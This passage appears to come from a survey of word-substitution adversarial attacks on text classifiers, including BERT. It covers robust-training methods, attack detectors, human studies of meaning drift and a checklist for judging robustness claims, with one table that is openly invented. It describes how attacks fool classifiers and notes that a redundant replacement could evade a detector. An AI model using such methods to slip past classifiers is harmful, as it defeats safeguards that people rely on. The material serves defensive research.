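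The search needs the entropy term because the network is nonlinear, so the worst point in the hull may lie between words. Suppose a word has one alternative with weight u, and the damage is u(1 − u). The damage is 0 for either real word and 0.25 for an even mixture. Without the entropy term, the network would be trained against this mixture, which no attacker can write. With α = 0.5, the mixture scores 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ −0.10 and either real word scores 0, so the search selects a real word.

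In Dong and colleagues' tests, this term helped most for a CNN on IMDB. Adding it with α = 10 raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack and from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS. Accuracy on unchanged reviews also rose, from 80.6% to 82.2%. For a model that sums word vectors, tested on SNLI, the gains were under 3 points.

The search adjusts the weights of all the words together, so each step after the first accounts for the changes already made to other words. It can still miss a damaging pair. In the earlier counterexample, the filter's response to replacements A and B has no effect until it passes 1.0. Halfway towards both replacements, the response is only 0.8, so the gradient is still zero.

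### Random starting points and synonyms of synonyms

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), by Zhou and colleagues, starts its search at random points in the hull, some of which will lie close to both A and B. It draws each point's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add to 1. One setting controls whether a typical draw is close to a single word or to the average of all the options. DNE then takes gradient steps from each starting point and trains on every point along the way.

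The hull also includes synonyms of synonyms, with smaller weights. When classifying a text, DNE averages predictions over 16 random copies drawn from the hulls of the words it receives. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "fine", these copies contain mixtures of the synonyms of "fine", some of which are not synonyms of "good". Training with the larger hull prepares the network for these mixtures. Training without it lowered accuracy under the genetic attack by 45 points on IMDB, and leaving out the gradient steps lowered accuracy by 34.6 points.

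The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results for an LSTM on IMDB. The genetic attack here did not use a language model to filter substitutes.

| Training | Unchanged texts | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Random synonyms | 89.7% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial replacements | 85.6% | 35.4% | 32.0% |
| IBP | 76.8% | 72.2% | 64.3% |
| DNE | 88.2% | 82.3% | 77.2% |

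The method in the third row trains on replacements chosen to raise the loss. With averaged word vectors instead of an LSTM, it reached 77.2% under the genetic attack, the same as DNE. One possible reason for the difference between the two models is that replacements interact more in an LSTM, so training has to search for combinations. However, a similar method tested by Dong and colleagues protected an LSTM better than a CNN under the genetic attack (72.5% against 51.2%), so the type of network may not explain the difference.

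### What the training changes and costs

Both methods update the vectors of a word and its synonyms together. To see how much this contributes to robustness, Dong and colleagues froze the word vectors from an ASCC-trained network and trained a new LSTM on them in the normal way. The new LSTM was 73.4% accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with GloVe vectors and 79.0% for full ASCC training.

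Much of the protection therefore comes from the word vectors, probably because synonyms end up closer together. This would also reduce interactions between replacements. If every replacement moves its vector half as far, the linear effects halve and the second-order term for a pair of words falls to a quarter.

Under the genetic attack, the ASCC-trained CNN scored about 3 points higher than the IBP-trained CNN of Jia and colleagues, but it lacks that network's certificate of robustness.

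ASCC also works with BERT, but with a large loss of accuracy on unchanged text. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

Training on an older graphics card took 1.5 GPU hours for the CNN on IMDB, 2 for the LSTM, and 12 to 15 for the SNLI networks. With ten search steps, each batch of texts needs roughly eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in normal training. DNE also needs more compute in use, since each answer takes 16 runs.

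More recent methods try to avoid the inner search. GBM (2025) and S-GBT (2026) penalise limits on the network's derivatives, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) train minGRU networks on interval bounds. Other recent methods leave the classifier unchanged and try to recognise attacked texts.

### Detecting attacked texts

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) ranks a text's words by gradient and masks the top 20 one at a time. It records how far each mask moves the classifier's vector for the whole text, and a small BiLSTM uses these movements to classify the text as attacked or clean. GPS was 86% to 92% accurate in tests with TextFooler, but less than 85% accurate in five of six settings with BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model.

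Masking one word at a time can reveal a joint effect because the other replacements stay in the text. Suppose the margin is 1.0 with either replacement A or replacement B alone and −0.5 with both. If masking a replaced word has about the same effect as restoring the original, masking either one raises the margin from −0.5 to about 1.0.

The check fails when replacements duplicate each other's effect. If replacements A and B each lower the margin to −0.5 alone, and both together also give −0.5, masking one leaves the margin at −0.5. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so their last replacement is necessary and masking it should have an effect. An attacker who knows about the detector could evade the check by adding a redundant replacement.

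Tuck and Verma found that masking moved the vectors of attacked texts about 1.9 times as far as those of ordinary texts. The ratio was almost the same whether the masked words were important or chosen at random. This suggests that the attacked text as a whole is unstable, which would help GPS even when it masks the wrong words.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words in ordinary text. ELECTRA scores each token separately, and RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens at once. If the classifier's confidence then changes by more than about 0.3, RTD-Guard treats the text as attacked. The method runs the classifier only twice and can catch duplicated replacements if ELECTRA finds enough of them.

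In one example, an attack changed eleven words of a sports report, producing phrases such as "routing bicycles capita time experiments". Masking five tokens restored the label "sports".

Across three datasets and four attacks, RTD-Guard caught 96.3% to 100% of attacked texts while flagging 10% of ordinary ones. That false-alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacked, it would flag about 98 attacked texts and 990 ordinary ones, so only one alarm in eleven would be real.

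The tests of both detectors used texts altered to fool only the classifier. An attacker who also had to fool ELECTRA would choose less conspicuous words, and the detection rates would probably fall.

### When the replacements change the meaning

All these methods assume that the correct label stays the same, which becomes less likely as more words change. In the invented phrase "a light, easy comedy", replacing "light" with "slight" or "easy" with "facile" might still leave mild praise, but making both replacements turns the phrase into a complaint. A classifier that changes its answer in response is right, but an attack would count the change as an error.

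In *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) show how a text's meaning drifts as more of its words are replaced. They replaced a growing share of the words in AG-News with substitutes chosen to fit the context, and used sentence encoders to measure similarity to the original, with identical texts scoring 100. The score was 91 with a quarter of the words replaced, 81 with half, 72 with three quarters and 60 with all of them.

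Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge single replacements made by four attacks, each shown with a few surrounding words. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above "somewhat agree" on whether they preserved the meaning, and the shares were lower still for PWWS (13%), BERT-Attack (7%) and BAE (3%). To estimate how many attacked texts contained only acceptable replacements, they raised each attack's share to the power of the number of words replaced. For TextFooler, this gives 24% for one replacement, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. After accounting for how many words each attack changed, they concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

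The multiplication assumes that whether one replacement is acceptable doesn't depend on the others. If bad replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts are valid than the estimate suggests. Fewer are valid if individually acceptable replacements combine badly, as in the comedy example. Even a much better attack would produce many invalid texts. If each of five replacements is acceptable 90% of the time, then by the same multiplication all five are acceptable in only 59% of texts.

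Morris and colleagues showed people the whole change and asked them to rate how well it preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and a genetic attack's texts averaged 2.70. One of TextFooler's changes replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike".

They then tightened TextFooler's rules by raising the minimum similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring the whole text to stay very similar to the original, and using a grammar checker to reject replacements that introduced errors. The table gives the results for BERT.

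| Task | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. A genetic search under the strict rules used about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's greedy search but succeeded on only slightly more MR texts (12.0%).

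These low rates do not prove that BERT withstands nearly all valid combinations. Hauser and colleagues point out that such strict limits also exclude replacements that people accept, and a valid combination may include one of them.

People agree that an attacked text has kept its label much more often than they agree that it has kept its meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people label original and attacked reviews of up to 50 words. They gave the original label to 88.8% of the unchanged texts and 71.9% of the attacked ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of disagreement.

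People gave the original label to 85.9% of the texts from TextFooler, 74.8% from PWWS, 63.5% from PSO, and 55.4% from BAE and CLARE. The last figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. PSO takes its replacements from HowNet, so the very high success rates with HowNet substitutes probably come partly from texts whose correct label had changed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing more words made texts less clear, less faithful to the original and more suspicious to readers, but they found no correlation with whether people gave the original label. Their sample mixed nine attacks with different rules, which could hide a correlation within any single attack.

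In two studies of IMDB reviews, which are longer, the attacks preserved sentiment more often. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 93% of TextFooler's successful texts kept their sentiment. People who tried to fool the same classifier by replacing words succeeded on 49% of reviews, but only 58% of their successful texts kept the sentiment. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people labelled attacked reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a few bad replacements seldom reverse it.

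Loss of meaning also affects training and certificates. Both require the classifier to assign the same label to every allowed text, including any whose correct label has changed. A network that met this requirement for a loose substitution set and a large budget would have learned to ignore real differences in meaning, which may explain some of the accuracy lost in robust training.

### A procedure for judging a claim

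A claim that a classifier withstands joint substitutions can be checked as follows:

1. Fix the substitution sets and the largest budget before testing, and derive every alternative from the original text.
2. Use the same texts for every method, and count a text that the classifier got wrong before the attack as an error. The S-GBT figures leave such texts out.
3. Plot accuracy against k, starting at k = 0. A single figure for an unlimited attack doesn't show whether one replacement or ten caused the failures.
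4. Run a joint search, such as beam or genetic search, as well as a ranked one. Count a text as correct only if it survives both. For short texts and small k, try every combination.
5. Attack each defended model afresh. Hauser and colleagues report that averaging over random copies cut TextFooler's success on AG-News from 52.4% to 3.9%, but they describe this as reversing attacks, which suggests that they reused texts made without the averaging. If a defence is random, average enough copies during the attack for the search to follow real effects and not noise.
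6. Report certified accuracy for the same texts, substitution sets and budgets, if the method allows it.
7. Repeat the attack with alternatives from a source that training did not use. Dong and colleagues trained and attacked with the same substitution sets, so their results don't show how ASCC handles other synonyms.
8. Ask people to label a sample of the successful texts at each k, mixed with unchanged ones. The unchanged texts show how often people disagree with the original labels anyway.

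The numbers in the next table are invented. Defence A was trained on single replacements and defence B on combinations. All figures are shares of the same 1,000 short texts. For k = 1, the certified figures come from trying every replacement.

| Defence and measure | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ranked search | 92% | 90% | 81% | 75% |
| A, joint search | 92% | 88% | 68% | 51% |
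| A, certified | 92% | 88% | 20% | 0% |
| B, ranked search | 86% | 85% | 80% | 77% |
| B, joint search | 86% | 84% | 78% | 73% |
| B, certified | 86% | 84% | 66% | 55% |

A is better at k = 1, by 88% to 84%, and B is better at k = 5. At k = 3, A would still seem slightly better with ranked search alone, but it is 10 points behind B with the joint search.

Leaving out the texts that each classifier got wrong before any substitution would hide the change in rank. At k = 1, A would score 88/92 (95.7%) and B would score 84/86 (97.7%), so B would seem better at every budget.

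At k = 5, B is certified to classify at least 55% of the texts correctly under any attack within the budget. A's worst-case accuracy is at most 51%, so no stronger attack could reverse their order on these texts. At k = 3, B's certified accuracy of 66% is below the 68% that A kept under attack, so the order remains unproven.
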